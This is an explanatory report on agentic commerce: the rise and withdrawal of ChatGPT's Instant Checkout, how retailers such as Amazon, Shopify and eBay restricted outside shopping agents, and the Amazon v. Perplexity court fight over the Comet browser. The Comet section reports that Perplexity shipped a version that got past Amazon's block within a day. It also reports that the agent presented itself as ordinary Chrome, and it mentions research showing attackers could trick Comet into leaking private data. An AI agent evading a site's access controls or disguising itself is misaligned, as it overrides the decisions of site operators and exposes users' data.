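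Stock could also change between feed updates. Forrester's *A Holiday Season Gift-Wrapped In Agentic Commerce* mentions event tickets and daily deals as products for which frequent updates might matter. Because the shop checked availability during checkout, an outdated listing would usually cause an error message rather than a sale the shop couldn't honour. The buyer would still have wasted time choosing the product.

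Stripe found that real shops were harder to connect than the protocol's short list of messages might suggest. Sadanani, who works on agentic payments at Stripe, writes in *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce* that sellers quickly ran into many edge cases once agents had to deal with live catalogues, stock, fraud systems and customer support queues. Stripe had every reason to make the integration sound easy.

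### The fee and the customer relationship

The shop remained the merchant of record. OpenAI did not disclose the size of its fee at launch but promised to refund the fee if the customer returned the product, according to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*.

According to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*, a Shopify spokesperson told The Information in January 2026 that Shopify merchants would pay OpenAI 4% of each sale. On the $31 kettle, that is $1.24, in addition to Shopify's own charges. A shop that would otherwise make a 10% profit on the sale would lose two-fifths of that profit. Retail Brew's *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee if customers buy* (2026) notes that merchants could opt out and that selling through Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot was still free at the time.

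OpenAI said that the fee did not influence its product results and that it did not favour Instant Checkout items. However, when several merchants sold the same product, it ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. A shop could therefore have had a reason to join even if it disliked the fee.

OpenAI also promised that merchants would keep control of their customer relationships. This was only partly true on Etsy, where ChatGPT buyers checked out as guests and had to link their Etsy accounts afterwards to leave a review, message the seller or file a support ticket. One seller told Modern Retail that their business depended heavily on reviews and that the extra steps worried them.

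### The launch promises

At launch, American users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans could buy from American Etsy sellers. OpenAI promised to add more than a million Shopify merchants, including Glossier, Skims, Spanx and Vuori, and planned to expand to other regions later, but gave no dates. Fradin said OpenAI was also working with several other large retailers, but she would not name them.

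Two weeks later, on October 14, Walmart (2025) announced that its customers and members of Sam's Club, its warehouse chain, would "soon" be able to shop through Instant Checkout. Doug McMillon, then Walmart's chief executive, said that online shopping had for years consisted of a search bar and a long list of results, and that this was about to change.

Etsy was a convenient place to start because a single integration could connect many sellers. Etsy included only sellers in its Offsite Ads program, which advertises their products elsewhere on the web and enrols them automatically. Three of the sellers Modern Retail contacted had not heard of the integration. Etsy said millions of items were available.

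In Instant Checkout's first week, Modern Retail asked ChatGPT for Etsy flower vases, dog mugs and decorations for a 1970s party. Dozens of products came up each time, but many couldn't be bought in the chat and instead had a "visit" button that led to Etsy's website.

### One item at a time

The first version of Instant Checkout allowed only one item per order. OpenAI said it would add multi-item carts next.

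The limit was in OpenAI's product, not in the protocol it was built on. OpenAI's specification for the protocol already allowed a list of items in each session, and Stripe's *Build the Agentic Commerce Protocol checkout endpoints* includes a sample order for three units of one product and one of another.

For example, someone might buy coffee, olive oil and pasta sauce from one grocery shop. The shop charges $6 for each delivery, refuses orders below $10 and gives loyalty members 10% off the goods in orders of at least $30. The prices are illustrative and exclude tax.

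| | Coffee alone | Olive oil alone | Pasta sauce alone | All three in one cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | $14.00 | $16.00 | $8.00 | $38.00 |
| Loyalty discount | None | None | None | −$3.80 |
| Delivery | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Total | $20.00 | $22.00 | Refused (below the $10 minimum) | $40.20 |

If the buyer orders each item separately, the coffee and the oil cost $42 in total, and the sauce is unavailable because it falls below the shop's order minimum. Buying all three in one cart costs $40.20. If the shop waived its minimum, three separate orders would cost $56, or $15.80 more than the cart. The difference is $12 in extra delivery charges and $3.80 from the lost discount.

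Even with carts added, the buyer might not have got the discount. The buyer details in OpenAI's specification were a name, an email address and a phone number, with no field for a loyalty number. A shop might have recognised a member by email or asked the person to sign in, but otherwise the cart would have cost $44.

The single-item limit would be more of a problem for groceries than for a single gift, such as a handmade mug. Walmart had promoted meal planning and restocking as uses for its partnership with OpenAI. The sample requests in Axios' *Walmart taps OpenAI for "AI-first" shopping through ChatGPT* were "plan a weeknight taco dinner" and "reorder my staples". With Instant Checkout as launched, a customer would have had to order the tortillas, beef and salsa separately.

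## Why Instant Checkout was withdrawn, October 2025 to March 2026

In November 2025, Walmart put about 200,000 products on sale through Instant Checkout, as the trade journalist Danny Goodwin reports in *Walmart*. Its executives were cautious about the results. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted David Guggina, the head of Walmart's US business, as saying the ChatGPT deal was in "very early days". By the end of March, OpenAI had dropped Instant Checkout and Walmart had replaced it with its own app inside ChatGPT.

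### Three weeks in March

On March 3, 2026, Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told a Morgan Stanley investor conference that only about a dozen of the company's merchants were selling through AI tools. Shopify's chief financial officer predicted the same day that thousands more would be live within weeks, according to Newsquawk's *Shopify (SHOP) CFO says thousands more merchants will be live* (2026).

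At the Morgan Stanley conference on March 4, Daniel Danker of Walmart called in-chat checkout the "most rudimentary version" of shopping through a chatbot and said it would be gone within a month. Walmart's transcript of the session, *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (2026), gives the time as 6:20 p.m. Eastern. The Information (2026) broke the news of OpenAI's retreat two hours later, so Walmart had planned its exit before the story appeared.

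An OpenAI spokesperson told The Information that purchases would now take place in apps that other companies build for ChatGPT. The article, *OpenAI Scales Back Shopping Plans for ChatGPT*, described the reasons for the change as unclear. It noted that few merchants had been selling through the feature. One person familiar with the project said OpenAI staff had realised that people were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there.

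OpenAI's statement said that Instant Checkout was moving to apps, "where purchases can happen more seamlessly". Forrester attributed the words "temporary" and "scale back" to OpenAI, but neither appears in the long passage of the statement that Paul Drecksler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans*. The Information described the change as "scaling back", and Danker had used "temporary" on stage that evening.

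Wired published Danker's conversion figure on March 18. CNBC reported on March 20 that OpenAI and Google were adjusting their shopping plans after early difficulties, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Google Refine Early AI Commerce Strategies*. OpenAI explained the withdrawal on March 24, saying that the first version of Instant Checkout "did not offer the level of flexibility" the company wanted to provide.

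OpenAI wrote that it wanted to give merchants flexibility in how they turned ChatGPT's users into customers. It did not mention failed orders or weak sales, but companies have little reason to publicize such problems, so the omission does not show whether either occurred.

Etsy's spokesperson told CNBC that an app would give Etsy more control over how shopping looked in ChatGPT, and could give retailers data about shoppers earlier in the shopping process. Retail Insight Network, which summarises the interview, reports that Instant Checkout had mainly shown merchants what happened after a completed purchase. For example, if 1,000 people looked at a mug and ten bought it, the shop would have learned mostly about the ten buyers.

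### A dozen shops out of a million

Finkelstein's count of a dozen included merchants selling through any AI tool, such as Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch*. About a month earlier, Shopify had told Forrester that the number live in ChatGPT was closer to 30 and rising. Finkelstein's later, broader count should have been higher, so Shopify probably used different definitions of a live merchant. Even 30 merchants would be only 0.003% of the million shops that OpenAI had promised.

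Finkelstein blamed the AI companies. He said at the conference that Shopify was "waiting for the agentic applications to continue opening the doors" (quoted in Aleksandra Sagan, *Shopify opened the AI shopping floodgates. So far, not much has happened*, 2026). The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there* supports him on one point, reporting that OpenAI had to connect each retailer individually.

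At least one large shop wanted to join and had to wait. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s retail push highlights AI’s data integration hurdle*, citing The Information, describes a Shopify merchant with about $300 million in annual sales that applied to the trial. When its chief executive asked Shopify for news, a representative said the rollout was going slowly. The merchant's experience weakens the theory that shops refused to take part. It does not show whether OpenAI or Shopify was responsible for the delay, and Shopify had an interest in blaming someone else because it was promoting AI sales to its investors.

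Etsy had millions of items available from the start, but a spokesperson told Modern Retail that Instant Checkout had not produced a large volume of sales, so a shortage of shops was not the only problem. The spokesperson said ChatGPT was still a new channel for many shoppers. Etsy did value the visitors that ChatGPT sent to its website.

The small number of merchants may still have hurt Etsy indirectly. Shoppers who usually saw links to outside websites would have had little reason to get used to paying inside ChatGPT. A wider launch might have changed that, but Etsy's experience suggests that adding a million shops would not have been enough by itself.

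### Product data and sales tax

Reports of bad product data go back to another article in The Information, *OpenAI's Shopping Ambitions Hit Messy Data Reality*, published while Instant Checkout was still running. Two people with knowledge of the work said that OpenAI, Shopify and Stripe were trying to standardise merchants' product information. The difficulty of doing so had kept most of the promised shops from offering in-chat checkout.

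EMARKETER explains that shops use stock labels such as "backorder" and "in stock" in incompatible ways, and often keep prices, product records and delivery information in separate systems. One shop might list a kettle as available because it is in the warehouse, and another because a supplier can send one in two weeks. The second listing would mislead a buyer who needs the kettle by Friday, even if ChatGPT read it correctly.

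The Information's sources described a slow rollout, not a high rate of failed orders. EMARKETER, citing the trading platform Webull, also says that inaccurate listings led to broken checkouts, but it doesn't say how many. Forrester didn't say how common sold-out items were in the results either.

The checkout worked in at least one test. For *OpenAI Puts Etsy and Shopify Inside ChatGPT’s Shopping Cart*, PYMNTS reporters asked for a poster under $10, narrowed the results to Etsy and bought one for $2 without leaving the chat. ChatGPT had already filled in the card details. One purchase is weak evidence of reliability across thousands of shops, but no published report gives a failure rate.

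Better data may have increased sales. On an earnings call after the withdrawal, Finkelstein said that traffic from AI searches using Shopify's catalogue converted at twice the rate of traffic from AI searches in general, which often relied on outdated information copied from websites (Marketing Brew, *Shopify is pushing forward with agents and AI*, 2026). Shopify sells access to this catalogue, and merchants whose products appear in it may differ from others in ways that also affect sales.

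Reports about sales tax became more dramatic as they spread. On February 10, 2026, two people who had spoken with OpenAI's commerce staff told The Information that the company had not decided how to handle tax collection on purchases made through its site. Tech Brew's *Is OpenAI entering its e-commerce era?* (2026) repeated the claim the next day and warned of financial penalties if OpenAI got it wrong. By March, The Decoder reported that OpenAI "still hadn't built systems to collect and remit state sales taxes". A reader could easily have concluded that nobody was collecting tax on ChatGPT orders.

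Shopifreaks' *OpenAI is having trouble with e-commerce basics like sales tax* (2026), which quotes more of the original article, reports that Etsy and Shopify were handling sales tax. The difficulty was in expanding to a wider range of goods, including big brands, because OpenAI might then have had to process more of each transaction itself, collect the tax, hire compliance staff and face state audits.

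OpenAI's terms of service made merchants responsible for their sales, but many American states require an online marketplace to collect tax on behalf of its sellers regardless of its terms. Shopifreaks argues that OpenAI looked like a marketplace because it processed payments and took a share of each sale. Sending buyers to the merchant's own checkout removes most of the risk of being liable for this tax, so tax could well have influenced the decision, though no one at OpenAI has said so publicly.

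### What Walmart's figure measured

The most specific result any retailer released was Danker's figure that products sold inside ChatGPT converted at one-third the rate of those that required a click to Walmart's website. ChatGPT had recommended the products in both cases, so the figure mainly reflects where people paid and is not evidence that the AI chose badly.

It is also hard to interpret, because the two groups contained different products. Walmart carries about half a billion items, of which 200,000 (0.04%) could be bought in the chat. Trade reports on Danker's interview do not mention Walmart testing the same product on similar shoppers and varying only the checkout.

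A difference in products can by itself create a gap in conversion rates. Suppose that 4% of people who see a phone charger buy it, that 0.5% of people who see a sofa do, and that the checkout makes no difference. A group of 20% chargers and 80% sofas sold in chat would have a conversion rate of 1.2%. If the other group were 90% chargers and 10% sofas, its rate would be 3.65%, about three times as high. Walmart's groups were probably not this lopsided, but a smaller imbalance could still account for part of the gap.

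It is also unclear which denominator Walmart used. It could have divided in-chat orders by the number of people who saw the product, or only by the number who tapped "Buy". For the other products, it could have counted everyone who saw the link, or only those who reached its website. In the invented example below, 10,000 people see a product of each kind.

| | Product with a "Buy" button in ChatGPT | Product with a link to Walmart's site |
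|---|---|---|
| People who see it | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People who click through to the site | Not applicable | 1,000 |
| Orders | 100 | 30 |
| Orders as a share of people who see it | 1% | 0.3% |
| Orders as a share of visitors to the site | Not applicable | 3% |

If Walmart compared 1% with 3%, in-chat checkout would appear to convert at one-third the rate for links, even though the "Buy" button produced more than three times as many orders. People who follow a link have already shown some interest, so counting only them raises the rate. Danker may well have used matching denominators, but no published account includes that detail.

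The definition of a conversion also matters. Online shops often count any order placed during a visit. If a shopper followed a link to a charger but bought milk instead, a shop using that definition would credit the link with a sale that in-chat checkout could not have made.

Despite these problems, the figure probably reflects a real disappointment. Walmart had far more data than it published, and it chose to replace the checkout within months. Danker called the experience "unsatisfying", and Etsy separately reported low sales. The size of the gap remains in doubt, so the figure alone is not enough reason for a retailer planning its own in-chat checkout to expect to lose two-thirds of its sales.

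### Five boxes

Danker blamed the gap on customers' fear of getting five boxes instead of one. In his example of a typical order, reported by PPC Land, a customer adds peanut butter in the app one day, aluminium foil the next, and then a birthday gift on the website the evening before checking out. Instant Checkout did not use this cart, and the customer had to pay for one product separately.

The best-selling products give this explanation some support. Many cost enough to avoid the shipping or small-basket fees that a separate order could add. Vitamin and protein supplements sold particularly well, often to people who had asked ChatGPT about GLP-1 weight-loss drugs and learned that they might need more nutrients. These buyers could reasonably have wanted only a single item, such as a tub of protein powder.

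Danker had already told investors about the supplement sales on March 4, when he also said that Walmart had recently launched Sparky, its own shopping chatbot, inside ChatGPT. Digital Commerce 360 therefore presented the sales as an early result for Sparky. But the Sparky app did not open until March 24, and PPC Land attributes the same sales to Instant Checkout. The sales show that Instant Checkout did sell some products, and Danker considered those purchases additional to Walmart's usual online business.

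Fees deter buyers for a different reason than fear does. A person who refuses to pay $6 to ship a $5 item is reacting to the price and would do the same on any website. Someone who expects five boxes is unsure how the system will behave. Neither reaction requires distrust of AI, and neither would disappear if ChatGPT became better at choosing products.

If separate orders were the main cause, the conversion gap should have been small for products people usually buy in a separate order, such as a set of tyres, and large for groceries. Automotive products were among the five categories that made up over half of Instant Checkout orders, which loosely fits this prediction. Testing it properly would require conversion rates for each category, but Walmart released only the overall comparison.

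Walmart considered single-item checkout a problem even for televisions, large purchases that should suit it, because nothing prompted the buyer to add HDMI cables. The buyer could end up with a television they couldn't connect, and Walmart would lose the sale of the cables.

Walmart had commercial reasons to prefer its own cart. Guggina said that people who used Sparky spent about 35% more per order than other shoppers, although people planning a large order may be more likely to use it. Walmart's global advertising business had grown 46% in a year to $6.4 billion, and it had begun testing ads inside Sparky in November 2025. The company would have wanted control of the shopping session even if Instant Checkout had converted fairly well.

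Single-item ordering is thus a convincing part of the explanation, though its share of the gap is unknown. People who clicked through to Walmart also had their saved addresses, membership benefits and a payment page they had used before, any of which could have raised the conversion rate.

### Earlier checkouts with no AI

Other technology companies had tried to take payment on behalf of shops, and some had given up. Google's Buy on Google service let people pay for a merchant's goods on Google's pages. Google stopped charging merchants commission in 2020 to attract more of them, and closed the service in 2023.

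Meta had a similar checkout in Facebook and Instagram. PPC Land reports that Meta phased it out by August 2025 and moved checkout back to merchants' own websites, saying this gave businesses more control. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout the following month and gave much the same reason for retreating from it half a year later.

Neither of the older products used an AI agent to complete the purchase. Their closure shows that a checkout on someone else's platform can struggle for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weak demand or merchants' wish to keep their customers. Google's experience suggests that removing OpenAI's 4% fee might not have saved Instant Checkout.

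Two closures are too few to show that people will pay only on a shop's own website, and TikTok Shop sells large volumes inside a video app. Its users often see a product demonstrated by someone they follow and buy it on impulse, whereas many people go to ChatGPT to compare options before deciding.

Some retailers were still willing to try in-chat checkout. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* reports that Gap said on March 24, the day OpenAI explained its change of plan, that it would sell its products directly inside Gemini. Google had just added multi-item baskets and links to loyalty memberships, which OpenAI had not fully delivered. Gap's results would be a better test of in-chat checkout than Walmart's, because shoppers would no longer have to order items one at a time.

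### Advertising and Amazon

OpenAI may also have seen advertising as a more promising way to earn money from shopping. It announced that it would start selling ads on January 16, 2026, according to MediaPost, almost seven weeks before the withdrawal became public. In February, it began testing ads with a minimum commitment of $200,000 per brand. Early participants included Target, Ford and Adobe.

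At a 4% fee, OpenAI would have needed $5 million in sales, or about 160,000 kettles at $31 each, to collect $200,000. With only a few dozen merchants connected, one advertiser could easily have brought in more than many months of commissions. Advertising also did not require OpenAI to connect merchants' stock, payment and refund systems.

The timing fits this explanation, but advertising did not require OpenAI to remove the "Buy" button. Amazon earns money from both ads and sales. A working checkout would have helped OpenAI sell ads by letting it tell brands which recommendations led to purchases. Advertising probably made Instant Checkout easier to give up, but it probably wasn't the reason the feature performed poorly.

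The Decoder notes that OpenAI had been counting on sales commissions and would lose some or all of that money to its app partners by withdrawing Instant Checkout. Sagan reports that the 4% fee on Shopify sales ended with the change. If OpenAI acted out of commercial interest, it must have expected little from those fees, at least in the near future.

Another theory concerns Amazon, which invested $15 billion in OpenAI in late February 2026 under a deal that let it invest up to $50 billion. Amazon had previously blocked ChatGPT from its product data. The Decoder suggested that Amazon might want to steer ChatGPT's users toward its own store. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* also discussed what the partnership could mean for AI shopping, but said the outcome was unknown.

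The timing is almost the only evidence that Amazon influenced the withdrawal. The rollout was already slow before Amazon invested, and Walmart opened its replacement app less than a month after the investment. An app that links customer accounts, loyalty benefits and payments probably took longer than that to plan and build. Amazon could have raised Instant Checkout during negotiations, before the deal was announced. But it would be strange for Amazon to use its influence against Instant Checkout and then let Walmart, one of its main rivals, build a more complete shop inside ChatGPT.

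OpenAI's move away from purchases was temporary. On November 11, 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) still described OpenAI's business tools as aimed at helping users find companies and products. Within two days, OpenAI had brought payment back through ChatGPT Wallet, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). That launch is hard to reconcile with a permanent switch from sales to advertising.

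### What replaced it

OpenAI kept the Agentic Commerce Protocol and extended it to product discovery. Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Best Buy and other large retailers connected to it so that ChatGPT could show their products. They had not handed over their checkouts, which suggests that many retailers objected to losing control of the sale rather than to appearing in ChatGPT.

Walmart's Sparky app reversed part of the original arrangement. ChatGPT still controls whether a Walmart product appears in an answer, but when the customer taps the product, Sparky takes over within ChatGPT. Once the customer links a Walmart account, Sparky can access the existing cart, apply membership benefits and suggest additional items. The customer can pay through Walmart or finish the order in the Walmart app the next day.

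Danker told investors that from this point Sparky selects and ranks the items shown. This gave Walmart influence over the recommendations as well as the payment. Danker acknowledged that Sparky was slow and gave poor answers often enough for some customers to dismiss it.

Shopify chose a simpler solution. On March 11, it told merchants by email that ChatGPT would become a sales channel for their stores by default, according to Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026). Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that the channel was live by March 24. When someone taps a product in ChatGPT's mobile app, the merchant's own checkout opens in a browser panel. On a computer, the merchant's store opens in a separate tab.

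The email promised that buyers could "complete purchases inside ChatGPT", which was also true of Instant Checkout, and the two could look rather similar on a phone. The important difference is that the merchant's software now runs the checkout, so discount codes and loyalty schemes can work as they do on the merchant's own website. OpenAI no longer has to connect each shop's ordering system, which helps explain how Shopify went from about a dozen participating merchants to millions in three weeks.

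Several people described the change as a redesign. Chris Jones, who runs the payments consultancy PSE Consulting, told TechRound that it "should not be seen as a failure of agentic commerce" and pointed to the difficulty of connecting autonomous agents to thousands of merchants. Consultancies such as his can earn money by helping companies make those connections. His explanation also fits Instant Checkout poorly, because it had very little autonomy.

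The investment bank Jefferies called the change a net positive for Shopify, according to *Shopify Stock To Rally 15% More?* (Yuvraj Malik, 2026). This may be correct, because sending buyers to Shopify's own checkouts gives it a larger role in the sale. Jefferies's assessment helps investors see who gained from the retreat, but it is little evidence of whether Instant Checkout had worked. Walmart and OpenAI also had good reason to present their new arrangement as progress.

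The view that the withdrawal was a redesign is strongest for Walmart, which had a replacement ready and kept selling in ChatGPT. It is weaker for Etsy, which was still working on an app and had not decided when or whether to rely on one. The analyst Benedict Evans (2026) notes that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT apps separately from Instant Checkout. OpenAI therefore closed one of two existing routes when it moved purchases to apps. Instant Checkout failed to meet OpenAI's promise of in-chat purchases from more than a million shops, but the failure had little to do with an AI system's ability to operate a checkout.

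The replacement was also slow to catch on. By late March, ChatGPT had more than 300 app integrations, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reports that they were hard to find and that partner companies had limited what the apps could do. Businesses were still reluctant to share customers with OpenAI, even though they now controlled the checkout.

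Shopify reported that orders from AI chats had grown fifteenfold since January 2025, but Dan Romanoff, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told Sagan that they had started from effectively zero, so almost any growth would look impressive. Kurt Elster, who works on Shopify stores for clients, said visitors from ChatGPT bought more often than those from other referral sources. Etsy and OpenAI's staff had noticed that people used ChatGPT to decide what to buy and then preferred to pay the shop. Elster's experience fits this pattern, though it is limited to the stores he oversees.

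## How retailers restricted outside agents, July 2025 to September 2026

Retailers regained control of the sale when OpenAI moved ChatGPT's purchases to merchants' own checkouts. But a browser agent can still use a customer's account to place an order without the retailer's agreement. From the summer of 2025, several large companies wrote rules against such purchases. Amazon also sued the maker of one agent and blocked another agent.

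### How a shop keeps an agent out

The mildest measure is a few lines in robots.txt, a public file in which a website lists the automated visitors it does not want, though software can ignore it. In August 2025, Amazon added six AI crawlers to its file, including ones from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). Crawlers collect pages for search engines or AI training and do not buy anything. Juozas Kaziukėnas, the independent analyst who spotted the change, thought it came too late to keep Amazon's data out of AI models.

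In July 2025, Shopify added a notice to the robots.txt files of its merchants' shops prohibiting "buy-for-me" agents and any automated process that completes a payment without a final review step. Terms of use have more legal force than robots.txt, at least against people who have accepted them, and eBay put a similar rule in the user agreement that took effect in February 2026. The agreement prohibits the use of automated tools on the site without eBay's permission, including buy-for-me agents and bots driven by language models. An agent that always stopped for buyer approval might have satisfied Shopify's wording but would still have needed eBay's permission.

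Amazon's terms already prohibited "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", as SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) notes. By August 2025, the terms also included conditions for AI agents. In March 2026, Amazon added an Agent Policy to its contract with sellers. PPC Land reports that the policy requires agents to identify themselves as automated and lets Amazon revoke their access.

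To enforce such rules, a shop has to recognise agents. Every browser sends a user-agent string, a short text that identifies the browser to a website. An agent can identify itself in this string, and the shop can then admit or refuse it. If the agent sends the same string as an ordinary browser, the shop has to look for subtler differences, such as patterns in its network traffic.

A shop can also let an agent read its public pages but stop it from using a customer's account. This is often enough to prevent a purchase, because the saved cards and addresses are in the account. Suspending the account would be more drastic and could lose the shop a customer.

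### Perplexity's Comet

Perplexity, an AI search company, released its Comet browser on July 9, 2025, to subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. It made Comet free for everyone on October 2. Comet runs on the user's own computer and works much like Google Chrome, but it has an optional assistant that can carry out tasks on websites.

Like Operator, the assistant works through a website one page and one action at a time, but in the user's own browser. If the user asks for the white kettle, the browser fetches a page from Amazon, and the assistant sends a screenshot or a copy of the page's code to Perplexity's servers, which send back the browser's next instruction. According to PPC Land's summary of Perplexity's appeal brief, the assistant could not log in to an Amazon account by itself and needed the user's further authorization to buy anything.

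Amazon and Perplexity had already quarrelled over Buy with Pro, a Perplexity feature that in November 2024 was placing customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. In a letter titled *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Amazon's lawyer complained that this broke Amazon Prime's rules and could make returns difficult, since the customer did not own the account. According to Amazon, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached a deal.

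Comet worked through customers' own accounts, which avoided the problem with returns, but Amazon still objected. PPC Land reports the events as Amazon described them in its later lawsuit. On August 4, 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, that agents had to identify themselves and that Comet's agent was not allowed in the store. Shevelenko replied that Comet was not "agentic", although Perplexity advertised it as such. On August 19, Amazon added a technical barrier to keep Comet's agent out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got past it.

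### The demand that Comet identify itself

Comet sent the same user-agent string as Google Chrome, and Amazon called this a disguise. Perplexity answered that Microsoft Edge, Brave and Opera, which are built on the same software as Chrome, send nearly the same string, and that no law required Comet to send a different one.

Perplexity's comparison is accurate for the browser but less convincing for the assistant. A person using Edge still chooses each click, and Amazon wanted to know when software was choosing instead. Amazon alleged that other browsers with AI agents marked the agent's requests. But it also acknowledged that it would use such a label to block Perplexity's assistant, which gave Perplexity an obvious reason to refuse to add one, even if it had nothing else to hide.

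In a letter dated October 31, Kaba gave Perplexity until 5 p.m. on November 3 to comply. Kaba argued that Comet "may not select the best price, delivery method, or recommendations" and that it did not offer customers the option to add a product to a delivery already on its way. Kaba also cited security research showing that attackers could trick Comet into revealing private data. The letter contains no count of wrong orders and no example of a customer who received the wrong product.

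On November 4, Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in San Francisco, its first lawsuit against an AI company over shopping agents. In a statement, Amazon compared agents to food delivery apps, which it said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity published a reply the same day, "Bullying is Not Innovation", which argued that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

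Amazon relied on two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute. Regardless of how well Comet shopped, Amazon's CFAA claim required it to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

### The injunction of March 2026

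On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. She found that Comet needed permission from both Amazon and its customers to enter the customers' accounts, but had only the customers' permission, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*.

Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeals court decision about a company that kept using Facebook with users' consent after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The court ruled that the users' consent was no longer enough once Facebook had objected. On this reading, a retailer can exclude any agent by sending its maker such a letter.

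At the hearing, the judge said that people "ought to be allowed to bring these kinds of shopping assistants in", but described herself as "kind of stuck" with a very broad statute. She refused Perplexity's request that Amazon put up a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the order turned out to be wrong.

Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported that a court had ordered Perplexity to stop making purchases on Amazon for now, but the appeals court suspended the injunction before it took effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). The order therefore never forced Perplexity's agent off Amazon, though it may have made other companies more cautious during those months.

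### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

On August 4, 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the injunction. Chesney had focused on whether Perplexity had permission to access Amazon's computers, but the panel concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed them at all.

The judges first considered the route the data took. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), they reasoned that only the user's browser exchanged messages with Amazon. Amazon's expert had conceded that Perplexity's machines sent no direct requests to Amazon's site.

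Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were not passive, because they directed the assistant's actions inside the customer's account. The panel therefore also considered whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers by using the assistant as its tool. It decided that the user, not Perplexity, had entered them, with the assistant's help. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access without authorization, which means a person or a company, and the judges held that the assistant was neither, however advanced it might be.

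The panel also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability. The CFAA is a criminal statute as well as a basis for lawsuits, so if Perplexity was accessing Amazon's computers illegally, a customer who asked Comet to buy a kettle might be helping to commit a crime. The panel thought it unlikely that Congress had intended this, and courts interpret real ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

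*Power Ventures* was an awkward precedent because the users in that case had also agreed to what the company did. The panel distinguished it because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's computer, and because the earlier judges had mostly discussed authorization and had taken access for granted. The California claim failed for much the same reason as the federal one, although the state statute defines access more broadly.

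SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that Amazon also lost on the harm it said it would suffer, because the judges found its evidence weak. They considered a worse shopping experience more abstract than the damage to a shop's reputation when customers do not receive the specific product they ordered. They also thought that users who had chosen the assistant would blame it rather than Amazon, and found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

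The reasoning is persuasive about who sent the messages, but less so about who decided what they contained. A user may ask for a kettle and then leave Perplexity's servers to choose every click. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this difficulty in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won against RMG, which, as Goldman reads the facts, supplied ticket brokers with software for buying tickets quickly and helped them run it. A court may treat a software company as the one acting if it helps its customers enough, but Goldman notes that nobody yet knows how much help is enough.

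### What Amazon can still do

The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two statutes on the evidence so far, and it sent the case back to Chesney. It wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose servers contacted a shop directly, could lead to a different result.

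The decision also did not require Amazon to serve Comet. Amazon could keep trying to detect and block Comet, and the court confirmed in a footnote that Amazon could regulate access through its terms of service for users. It could also bring other claims against Perplexity, such as breach of contract or interference with its property. Such claims can matter, as an earlier dispute over automated visitors shows. In 2022 the data company hiQ won a ruling from the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn pages did not violate the CFAA. Ropes & Gray points out that hiQ then lost on LinkedIn's claim under its user agreement and accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

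The panel was concerned about customers' criminal liability, but a customer who uses Comet may also be breaking a contract with Amazon. Amazon seems more likely to suspend the customer's account than to sue, because suing its own customers would make little business sense.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on August 18 to reconsider the panel's decision (Yona, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*), and the court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then returned to the lower court and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can prove that, the accusation may affect the case, because the panel's decision depended heavily on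 the servers' activity.

### Amazon's block of Muse

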